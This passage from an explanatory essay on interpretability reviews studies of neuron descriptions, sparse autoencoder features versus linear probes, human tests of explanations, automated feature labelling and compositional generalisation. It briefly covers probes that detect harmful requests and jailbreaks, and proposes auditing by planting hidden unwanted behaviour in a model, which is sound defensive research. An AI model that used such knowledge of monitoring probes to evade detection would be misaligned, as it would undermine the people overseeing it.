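For example, if ablation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the best possible replacement would lower it to 2.02, then 0.08 of the damage is repairable. The descriptions recovered 73% of the repairable damage on average, which would lower the loss here to about 2.04. The result applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues say neurons have most of their influence there, though in image classifiers the very highest activations turned out to account for little of a neuron's effect.

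AI agents also used the descriptions to write text intended to activate each neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something about the neurons, since a description that only listed known examples would be little help in writing text that produces stronger activations than those examples.

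All these tests concern one neuron at a time, but behaviour usually depends on many. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong generally requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can make sense of them, but no single description explains the answer.

Readable neurons can be useful in practice even if their descriptions don't explain everything they do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering models, they were about as good as trained methods.

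High average accuracy is not enough for people who want to anticipate dangerous behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for studying models' internals was to foresee harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A neuron's description could be right on nearly all ordinary text and wrong in exactly those situations. These errors would barely lower its average accuracy on a large collection of text.

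Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, thinks the field is nowhere near such understanding. According to Newsroom America, he believes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. It isn't clear how to measure that share. But Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, just as a person can know what most of the words in a contract mean without knowing what it commits anyone to.

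Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In the article's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata himself calls it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and these neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

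## Do the parts help people predict, find and change a model's behaviour?

An incomplete list of readable neurons or features can still be worth having if it helps people do something they want to do. The easiest test is whether a person can give a part a label that fits the texts that activate it. A harder test is whether the labels help people predict what the model will do on new text. A test that is harder still is whether the labels help with a practical task, such as catching harmful requests, more than simpler tools do.

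A part can pass the easiest test and fail the others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". The feature separates English sentences that contain "living room" from other English sentences almost perfectly. Someone relying on the label would expect it to respond to the French phrase too, but it isn't active there at all.

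Much of the evidence that parts are readable concerns their labels. Bricken and colleagues' ratings of features and Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons mainly show how well people or machines can describe when a part is active. A person could predict this activity perfectly and still not know what the model will write.

### Experiments with simple models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone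 saw the same apartments and predictions, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, participants guessed the price the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model with its formula hidden, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

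The researchers also tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment was $700,000 higher with three bathrooms than with one. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

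The formula may have given people too much to think about. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Seeing the parts helped people work out what the model would predict but distracted them from asking whether the prediction made sense, which an auditor also needs to do.

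Nobody can give people a readable formula for a whole language model, so they would have to work with partial explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested such explanations for small neural networks. Their 32 participants, all students with some training in computer science or statistics, predicted whether a network would call a film review positive or put a person's income above $50,000. They first predicted without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same cases again. In one version of the test, the explanations covered other examples. In another, they covered an original text or record, and participants predicted the network's answer for an altered version. The researchers used equal numbers of cases the network got right and wrong, so participants couldn't do well by just giving the correct answer.

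Two of the five methods clearly helped, each in one setting. LIME, which approximates the network near one example with a small linear formula, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points. A method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. No method clearly helped with film reviews, where the largest average gain was 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Even the two successes need some caution, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and we would expect about one to look significant by luck if the explanations had no effect.

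People couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. On film reviews, participants gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7, but it improved their accuracy by only one percentage point. Their ratings of individual explanations also didn't predict whether they would answer correctly. Asking people whether a list of features makes sense is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is useful.

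In one case, an explanation failed to help participants predict what the network would do. The network gave a positive label to a review that called a film "bittersweet", and the explanation pointed to that word alone. Participants then had to predict the label after several words had changed, with "teary" in place of "bittersweet". The explanation had identified a word that was enough for a positive label, but it didn't show what the network would do without that word. A description of what a feature represents has the same limitation until someone ablates the feature.

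Explanations also take time to read. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Participants used short lists of rules to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied the rules' length and the number of new concepts in them. Each new concept combined several conditions, such as an alien being calm and the weather being sunny.

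People took about 10 seconds longer to answer when the rules were longer, and about 20 seconds longer when the rules introduced more new concepts. They were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules gave each concept a name than when the rules spelled out the same conditions. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

The result about names poses a problem for methods that explain a model by naming its parts. Names make an explanation shorter, but the reader has to look up what they mean. The experiment also used at most five new concepts, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 components behind a single word.

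### Studies with language models

These experiments used linear formulas, small networks and hand-written rules. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study yet in which some participants see a language model's features or circuits and others don't.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers, rather than features, helped 28 participants predict how it would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Fluent descriptions of features could also make people much more confident but hardly more accurate.

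Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave people features to work with but had no comparison group. Five PhD students, all familiar with sparse autoencoders, spent half an hour exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics. They could rank its 6,144 features by how often the model made a particular mistake on the articles that activated each feature. They could also read extracts from those articles and type in their own text.

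The students liked the tool but had trouble checking their ideas about what a feature did. When they pasted an extract into the test box, the feature could respond differently, because the rest of the article had affected its original activation. Some found features linked to many errors but couldn't tell from the extracts whether the model or the article's official label was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active on one text, rather than study each one separately. These comments are useful for the tool's design, but they don't show whether the students could predict the model's behaviour better after using it.

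### Features against linear probes

Tasks that have a right answer make comparison easier. A researcher might want to know, for example, whether a user is asking for something harmful. The usual simple tool is a linear probe, which gives each entry of the activation vector x a weight, adds the weighted entries together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)).

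Suppose an activation has two entries, x = (2, 1), the weights are w = (1.5, −1), and b is zero. The total is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Training on labelled examples sets w and b.

A feature probe works the same way, but its input is the activations of a few sparse autoencoder features instead of x. This could help when there are few examples. A model's activation vector has thousands of entries, so many sets of weights will fit 20 examples by coincidence. A coincidental fit is less likely with a handful of meaningful features. But the autoencoder computes its features from x, so they can't contain any information that x lacks.

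Kantamneni and colleagues compared feature probes with other methods on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on a separate set of examples and measured its score on a final test. They did this with and without feature probes among the options. When feature probes were included, they chose one for 14 datasets, but the average test score was slightly lower.

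The researchers also tried conditions in which meaningful features should help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled some examples. Features didn't consistently improve results in any of these cases. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, ordinary probes generally did better. The living-room feature illustrates one reason for this.

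An earlier result from Anthropic slightly favoured feature probes, but it came from one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues considered the comparison weak. The Anthropic researchers had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, feature probes won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probe a better way to combine information from different tokens.

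Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a problem with more practical importance, detecting harmful requests. Some of their requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

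The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new requests, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This suggests the autoencoder lost some of the information about harmful intent.

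These results don't show that the model lacks readable parts. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a single concept for the model, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the probe picks up a mixture of many concepts. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda worked on both and both rely mainly on Gemma 2 9B and the same family of autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders from another group.

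Other researchers' results are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one study in which features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. In another, features worked less well than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Smith and colleagues think it is significant that clear successes are so hard to find, and their team has made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

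### Looking for something unknown

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, and people can look through them for concepts they didn't expect. This may be the best reason to use features, and a comparison on a known concept doesn't measure this advantage.

While studying harmful requests, Smith and colleagues used features to discover that their harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as brackets at the end. A probe could have scored well by detecting the brackets, so they removed these differences. The ordinary probe in their comparison therefore benefited from a correction that features had helped them make.

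Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a feature that seemed to distinguish text by people from text by ChatGPT, but was mainly active on punctuation. In the dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. Another feature did not always match the official labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences it picked out did look ungrammatical. A vote among three language models differed from 25% of a sample of the labels. Some of those differences may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels in a similar check.

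In both cases, the researchers later found that an ordinary classifier could reveal the same problem. The classifier for ChatGPT text responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text, and the classifier for grammar also picked out ungrammatical sentences with the wrong label. Features are therefore not the only way to reveal these problems, but they may still help people discover them. The researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the simpler method, and someone without the features might never have thought to check for full stops. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found their formatting problem without features, given more time.

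Auditing a model for hidden problems is a form of discovery with higher stakes, and Smith and colleagues consider it one of the more promising uses of features. The fairest test would be to plant an unwanted behaviour in a model and ask several teams to find it, some using features and some using only ordinary tools. If the teams with features can question the model and search its training data, the other teams should be able to as well. Otherwise features would only have to be better than no tools, which is a much easier test to pass.

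### Changing what a model does

Changing a part that responds to a concept may not change the model's behaviour. A feature may be active on the word "coffee" because later layers use information about the topic, without making the model any more likely to write about coffee.

This distinction may explain some poor results in steering. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared steering with features to several other methods, including prompting for the desired behaviour, and steering with features did badly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) replies that choosing better features closes most of the gap. Researchers usually choose a feature by its label, which describes the texts that activate it. These activations are a poor guide to which features will steer well, and a feature's effect on the output is a better one. Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit relied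 on the same distinction, because it changed what a component writes but not what it reads.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), two of the most active features on a prompt asking for output in JSON, a format for structured data, seemed relevant, and one had a label about code. Strengthening them didn't improve the model's performance. For writing in capital letters, the paper suggests that the useful feature was one labelled "rules and conditions in user agreements", which someone choosing from a list of labels would be unlikely to pick.

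Developers have nevertheless found uses for features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a model that sometimes switched to Chinese when answering English prompts. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were on one of these answers, found a feature for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. In this case, the feature that revealed the problem was also the right one to change, perhaps because the choice of language affects almost every word the model writes. The method would also have to work better than adding "answer in English" to the prompt to justify the extra work.

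*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) found that strengthening a few features associated with a language improved performance on tasks in that language. Two simple controls were less effective. Rescaling the whole activation vector had almost no effect, and strengthening selected entries of the vector helped much less than strengthening features. The improvement from strengthening features was much smaller on mathematical problems.

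Similarly, a successful edit to a fact doesn't prove that researchers have found where the model stores it. Suppose a model retrieves "Austin" as the capital of Texas in an early layer, and a later layer carries the name to the output. A researcher could replace "Austin" with another city in the later layer, and the edit would work although that layer doesn't store the fact. Finding where the fact is stored also doesn't tell researchers which edit will work, because deleting it there might change nothing if the model has a second copy elsewhere.

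*Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead starts by altering the model's weights to change a fact, using a method called MEMIT, and then compares attribution graphs from before and after the edit. In the cases it examined, the features whose role had changed were recognisably about the edited fact. The comparison is a convenient way to find a few relevant features in a large graph, but it picks out features that the edit affects, and some of these may only pass the answer along.

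### Machines that read the parts

Language models write most feature labels, because people can't label features by hand at the scale researchers need. In a study of image features, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to name two features and predict their activations on new images. At that rate, a dictionary of 131,072 features would take more than 27,000 hours.

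*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical procedure:

1. Take a 64-token extract from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the feature's activation at every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 extracts that activate the feature most, and ask it to explain when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and have it guess the activations on ten other extracts, half of them chosen at random.
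4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

For example, if the real activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the guesses are 0, 0, 6 and 2, the correlation is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

More recent systems automate more of the labelling. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes a label for a feature, tests it against the feature's real activations, and revises it when it fails. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features in circuits, which takes researchers a lot of time to do by hand.

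Language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for people at this job. In *C²R* (2026), three people followed the same steps as GPT-5-mini for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5-mini's predictions of when a feature would be active matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between the scores was 0.74. The sample of people and features was small, but the result suggests that the labels are about as good as the ones people would write.

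Such labels can still be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that almost perfectly identified examples connected with Italy, although its automatic label described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on a different model, warns that being able to label a feature doesn't show that the label captures its role in the computation.

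Some researchers also use machines to judge whether explanations would help people predict a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one AI agent with explanations and another without them, and has both predict the original model's outputs. The usefulness of the explanations is the difference in accuracy:

usefulness = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

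If the agents score 75% and 70%, the explanations are credited with the 5-point difference. The paper uses this difference to estimate how useful the explanations are to people, because earlier studies had found that the two are correlated.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how such scores can mislead. They asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was right half the time. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of its answers without seeing any explanations or examples of its behaviour. Always giving the correct answer would score only 50%, so the language models must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. A language model that already tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier can therefore appear to understand it.

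Adding explanations made little difference. In one comparison, a classifier used biographies to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Language models scored 71.2% with either. Poché and colleagues suspect, but say they haven't proved, that the models mostly solved the classification task themselves instead of using the explanations. The explanations helped more on harder tasks, such as distinguishing easily confused emotions.

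Hiding the category names creates a different problem. If the language model has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", it can't rely on the names, but an explanation can raise its score just by linking Class 0 to surgeons. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, and it beat every other concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Subtracting the score without explanations wouldn't solve this problem, because revealing the names raises only the score with explanations.

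People may also respond to the same information differently from a language model. In the study of GPT-4's explanations, a language model judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. How much an explanation helps a model may therefore be a poor guide to how much it would help a person.

An AI agent could also read descriptions of far more parts than a person could, including all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. If the agent predicted the model's behaviour well, this would show that the descriptions contain useful information, but no person would understand the model. People who acted on the agent's conclusions would have to trust it and would need another way to check its work.

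## Does compositional structure help machines learn?

Compositional structure might help a machine even if no person ever looks at that structure. As in the earlier example of 1,000 objects, a learner that reuses parts needs fewer examples and can handle new combinations. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) adds that trying to cover every combination by collecting more data will eventually run into physical limits.

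People use this argument to support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a compositional language is easier to learn than an irregular one. The second is that a network learns better if its own internals consist of reusable parts. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because a network can learn a compositional language as a long list. *Modularity and Compositionality* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that most so-called compositional training is only training on compositional data. Engineers have a reason to build models out of parts only if the second claim is true.

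### Ten languages and three kinds of learner

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, tested the claim about data with ten small artificial languages. Groups of people had invented the languages in an earlier experiment by describing moving shapes to each other. Each language has 23 labels, each naming one of four shapes moving in a particular direction. In some languages, related scenes have related labels, such as "fest-ii" and "fest-ui" for one shape moving in two directions, while in others the labels for such scenes are unrelated, such as "kuim" and "goom".

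To score a language's structure, the researchers compared every pair of labels in two ways. The difference in meaning is 1 if the shapes differ, plus the difference in angle divided by 180. The difference in form is the number of characters someone would have to change, add or remove to turn one label into the other, divided by the label's length. In one language, shape 3 is "muif-a" when it moves at 45 degrees and "muif-e" at 135 degrees, while shape 2 is "pok-e" at 135 degrees. This gives

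- "muif-a" and "muif-e": 90/180 = 0.5 in meaning, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 in form
- "muif-a" and "pok-e": 1 + 90/180 = 1.5 in meaning, 5/6 ≈ 0.83 in form.

The structure score, which researchers call topographic similarity, is the correlation between the two differences across all pairs. It is high when similar scenes have similar labels. The ten languages had scores ranging from below 0.1 to 0.85.

A hundred people had already learned the languages, ten for each. Galke and colleagues gave the same languages to GPT-3.5 and to recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. They trained 1,000 recurrent networks from scratch, 100 for each language. They didn't train GPT-3.5 any further, but put all 23 scenes and labels in its prompt, followed by a scene without a label for it to complete. Each learner then had to label scenes it hadn't seen:

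| Structure of the language | New scene | A person | A recurrent network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Shape 2 at 360 degrees | kokoke | seefe | tik-tik |
| Middle | Shape 3 at 60 degrees | powi | powu-u-u | powee |
| High | Shape 2 at 360 degrees | nif-k | nif-kks | nif-k |

A new scene has no correct label, so the researchers used the same kind of correlation as before to measure whether each learner gave similar labels to similar scenes. People, recurrent networks and GPT-3.5 all generalised more systematically when the language had more structure. With more structure, both kinds of model also produced labels closer to the ones people chose, and recurrent networks that had learned the same language agreed more with each other.

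Part of this result follows from the measure, because an unstructured language has no pattern to extend and no learner could score well on it. But the experiment also shows that the networks used the structure when it was there, even though they could have memorised 23 labels without learning any pattern.

Structure also brought learners' wrong labels closer to the right ones on scenes they had already seen. For example, one person learning a structured language wrote "pti-ssk" instead of "pti-kks", which gets the shape right but the direction wrong. In an unstructured language, another person wrote "moof" instead of "wufk". People mislabelled 33% of the scenes they had already seen, recurrent networks 14% and GPT-3.5 7%, although GPT-3.5 only had to copy the label from its prompt.

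The advantage in memorising didn't last. After 40 rounds of training, an increase of one standard deviation in structure brought the recurrent networks' labels closer to the correct ones by 0.094, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 100 rounds the difference was 0.005, because the networks had learned nearly everything. The advantage on new scenes grew with training, which fits the argument that structure matters most when a learner can't see every case.

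The recurrent networks had some help because they received each scene with its parts already separated, as four numbers for the shape and two for the direction. Galke and colleagues expect that learning from raw images would be harder, since the networks would first have to learn to extract shape and direction.

In tests on real languages, models were worse at predicting the forms of unfamiliar words when the language was more irregular, with a rank correlation of −0.96. A correlation that strong is a little suspicious, because the two measures may capture nearly the same thing.

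### The same question with a newer model

This experiment used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that is several generations out of date. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) came close to replicating it with Llama 3 70B, but let the model change the language as well as learn it. The language began as random labels, such as "watopo", for groups of one, two or three coloured shapes. Two copies of Llama took turns labelling a group, which the other copy tried to pick out from several alternatives. The labels they used then replaced the old ones in their prompts.

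The languages became more structured over four rounds of this game. The copies then labelled 12 groups that hadn't appeared in the game, and their labels were more systematic in the more structured languages (the correlation was 0.735). In the most structured language, "su" meant one, "pepi" meant two and "pitite" meant three, and "ginupepi" meant two of shape 2.

However, as the language gained structure, it stopped distinguishing colours, so "ginupepi" was the label for two copies of shape 2 whether they were blue, orange or green. Across all the simulations, only 62% of the labels in the final test were unique. Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed some of the languages through eight generations, each learning from some of the labels the previous one had produced. The labels became much easier for Llama to reproduce, but they also became longer and more ambiguous, and the share of unique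 labels fell from 71% to 52%.

People do something similar. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes experiments by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which each participant learned an invented language from the previous participant's answers. Within a few generations, people were using "tuge" for anything that moved horizontally, whatever its shape or colour. Fewer words make a language easier to learn, and a language with only one word would be the easiest. Labels with a separate part for each property appeared only in a second experiment, in which the researchers removed scenes that shared a word before passing the language on. Pressure to be easy to learn produces compositional languages only when there is also pressure to tell things apart.

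Llama 3 is no longer recent. Both experiments with language models tested what a model learns from a prompt, which may differ from what it learns in training.

### Languages that networks invent

The strongest evidence against a link between compositionality and generalisation comes from networks that invent their own language. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of recurrent networks to play a game. A sender sees an object with two to four attributes and sends a short sequence of symbols, which mean nothing at first. A receiver sees only the symbols and has to reconstruct the object. The researchers trained each pair on 90% of the possible objects and tested it on the rest. For example, a pair might train on blue triangles and red circles, then have to communicate about blue circles.

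Pairs that trained on a large enough range of objects could communicate about new ones almost perfectly. This effect remained when the researchers kept the number of different training examples the same, so it came from the variety of objects.

The researchers scored the languages for compositionality with topographic similarity and two new measures. One of these, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message carries information about only one attribute. For the symbol sⱼ in position j, let a₁ be the attribute it says most about and a₂ the runner-up. In a message of L symbols, the score is

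(1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here I is the number of bits the symbol gives about the attribute, and H is the most bits the symbol could carry, given how often each symbol occurs. If a position could carry 3 bits and gives 2.4 bits about colour and 0.3 about shape, it contributes (2.4 − 0.3)/3 = 0.7. A language in which every position stands for exactly one attribute scores 1.

The scores barely predicted which languages would generalise. At least one measure correlated significantly with accuracy on new objects in only 4 of the 141 versions of the game, close to what chance would produce. In one version with 10,000 possible objects, languages with over 98% accuracy had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

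A language with a high positional score will probably generalise, although a language can also generalise without being compositional in this sense. Among languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90% reached an accuracy of more than 80% on new objects. For topographic similarity, the measure that Galke and colleagues used, the figure was only 11%. A high score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that a language has the right kind of structure.

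Galke and colleagues, by contrast, found that structure did help their networks. The main difference is that those networks had to learn a language that already existed, while the sender and receiver in the game develop one together and can get used to almost any code. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by pairing a trained sender, left unchanged, with a new receiver. The more compositional a language was, the faster new receivers learned it, with correlations of up to 0.87, and the better they did on new objects. The advantage was smaller for receivers with a different design from the original. Compositionality seems to help networks that learn an existing language more than it helps the networks that invented it.

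Even new learners don't always benefit from compositionality. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) reports that non-compositional languages could be as easy to learn as compositional ones, or easier, depending on the task. As an invented example, suppose the receiver sees a message about two numbers and only has to give their total. A language with a word for each total suits this task better than one that names both numbers, even though the words for totals don't match the parts of the input. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) reports that the non-compositional languages in such experiments sometimes led to better generalisation too.

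These networks were tiny, and Chaabouni and colleagues couldn't get transformers to play their game successfully. Their results show that generalising doesn't require a compositional code, but they don't show what large models do.

### Networks that failed on compositional data

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a language that follows simple rules without exceptions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate commands into actions, then tested them on new commands. The results suggest that compositional data alone isn't enough for networks to generalize well.

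When Lake and Baroni chose the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Their standard network scored about 93% after training on just 4% of the commands, but only about 5% after training on 1%.

The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that require up to 22 actions, the best network correctly carried out only 20.8% of commands that require more. One of these was "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which requires 25 actions but uses only familiar pieces. Stopping too early was part of the problem, but even when told how many actions to produce, the network got only 60.2% right.

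In another test, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while other verbs appeared in all sorts of commands. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", which a person who knows "walk twice" would find trivial. According to a review by Baroni, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), they failed, and they also failed when they had to combine "around" and "right" for the first time. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) explains the failure on new verbs by the fact that a network generalises to a word based on its similarity to other words, and a verb seen only by itself doesn't end up with a vector like those of "run" and "look".

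SCAN is only one test, and it has weaknesses. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that it doesn't always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions, some networks that did well on SCAN did not do well. Convolutional networks, which process several neighbouring words at once, did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors followed no pattern, as if the networks hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

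*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that many transformers have since reached high accuracy on such tests. Researchers achieved this by changing the architecture, adding more varied training examples, or using meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. The survey counts Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-learning study, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, among those with excellent results.

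Meta-learning works without built-in modules because it makes memorising word meanings useless. If "jump" stands for a different action in each problem, a network gains by learning how to apply "twice" to whatever "jump" currently means. When Tang and colleagues trained their network on problems of this kind, it developed an internal mechanism for composition, and they could trace how that mechanism used position marks to combine symbols the network had just learned.

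Good results on SCAN alone don't show that a network is compositional internally. *Modularity and Compositionality* argues that large models do well on this kind of test mostly because they had enough data, and that memorisation can look very much like composition from the outside. The post is an informal opinion, but Lake and Baroni's results show how a test can mislead. If they had tested only randomly chosen commands, they would have concluded that recurrent networks had mastered the language.

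### Does scale replace built-in parts?

Redhardt and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network with no modules would learn to combine parts if it was large enough and saw enough combinations. They needed tasks with known parts, so they built each task from a few modules out of a fixed set. Every module is a table of weights Θₖ, and a task adds up the modules it uses, each with a strength zₖ:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx).

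Suppose the input x is 2, one module multiplies by 3 and another by −1, and their strengths are 1 and 0.5. The sum is 1 × 3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) × 2 = 5. The final table Ω, which is the same for every task, turns this sum into the output. The ordinary network, which isn't built from modules, receives x and a description of the task and has to produce the same output.

The network succeeded on combinations of modules it had never trained on, and it did better with more tasks and more neurons. The improvement with more neurons is surprising because a larger network also has more room to memorise. With 16 modules and three in each task, its scores on new combinations were between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. It didn't matter much whether the task description listed the modules, named them in English or only gave examples of inputs and outputs, although some descriptions required a larger network.

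Networks might learn to reuse parts because doing so takes less room than memorising every combination. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three out of 32, so a network that memorised each combination would need about nine times as much room if the number of modules doubled. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so doubling the modules at most doubles the neurons needed. They proved only that such a network exists, and left open whether training will find it.

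Scale did not help with every kind of training data. The network failed if a module never appeared in training or if some modules were never combined with the rest. It did noticeably worse with modules that appeared rarely, but had no trouble when a few modules were especially common.

These conditions help explain the results on SCAN. A random selection of training commands contains every word in many combinations, but the training set for the "jump" test contains "jump" only by itself. More examples of "jump" alone would not have helped, because nothing in them connects "jump" to "twice". People can still combine a new verb with familiar words because they assume it will work like the verbs they already know.

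*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about image models. Training on more combinations of concepts improved generalisation, while more data alone did not. With enough combinations, the models represented a picture as a sum of separate pieces, one for each concept. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

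So built-in parts are not necessary, at least for these synthetic tasks, but they may still save data. Redhardt and colleagues found that architecture still made a difference, with transformers needing fewer training tasks than simpler networks. They also acknowledge that large models often perform worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, with a gap that doesn't close as the models grow. Nobody knows the true parts of ordinary text, so nobody can check whether a language model's training data covers them well enough.

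### Modules that form by themselves

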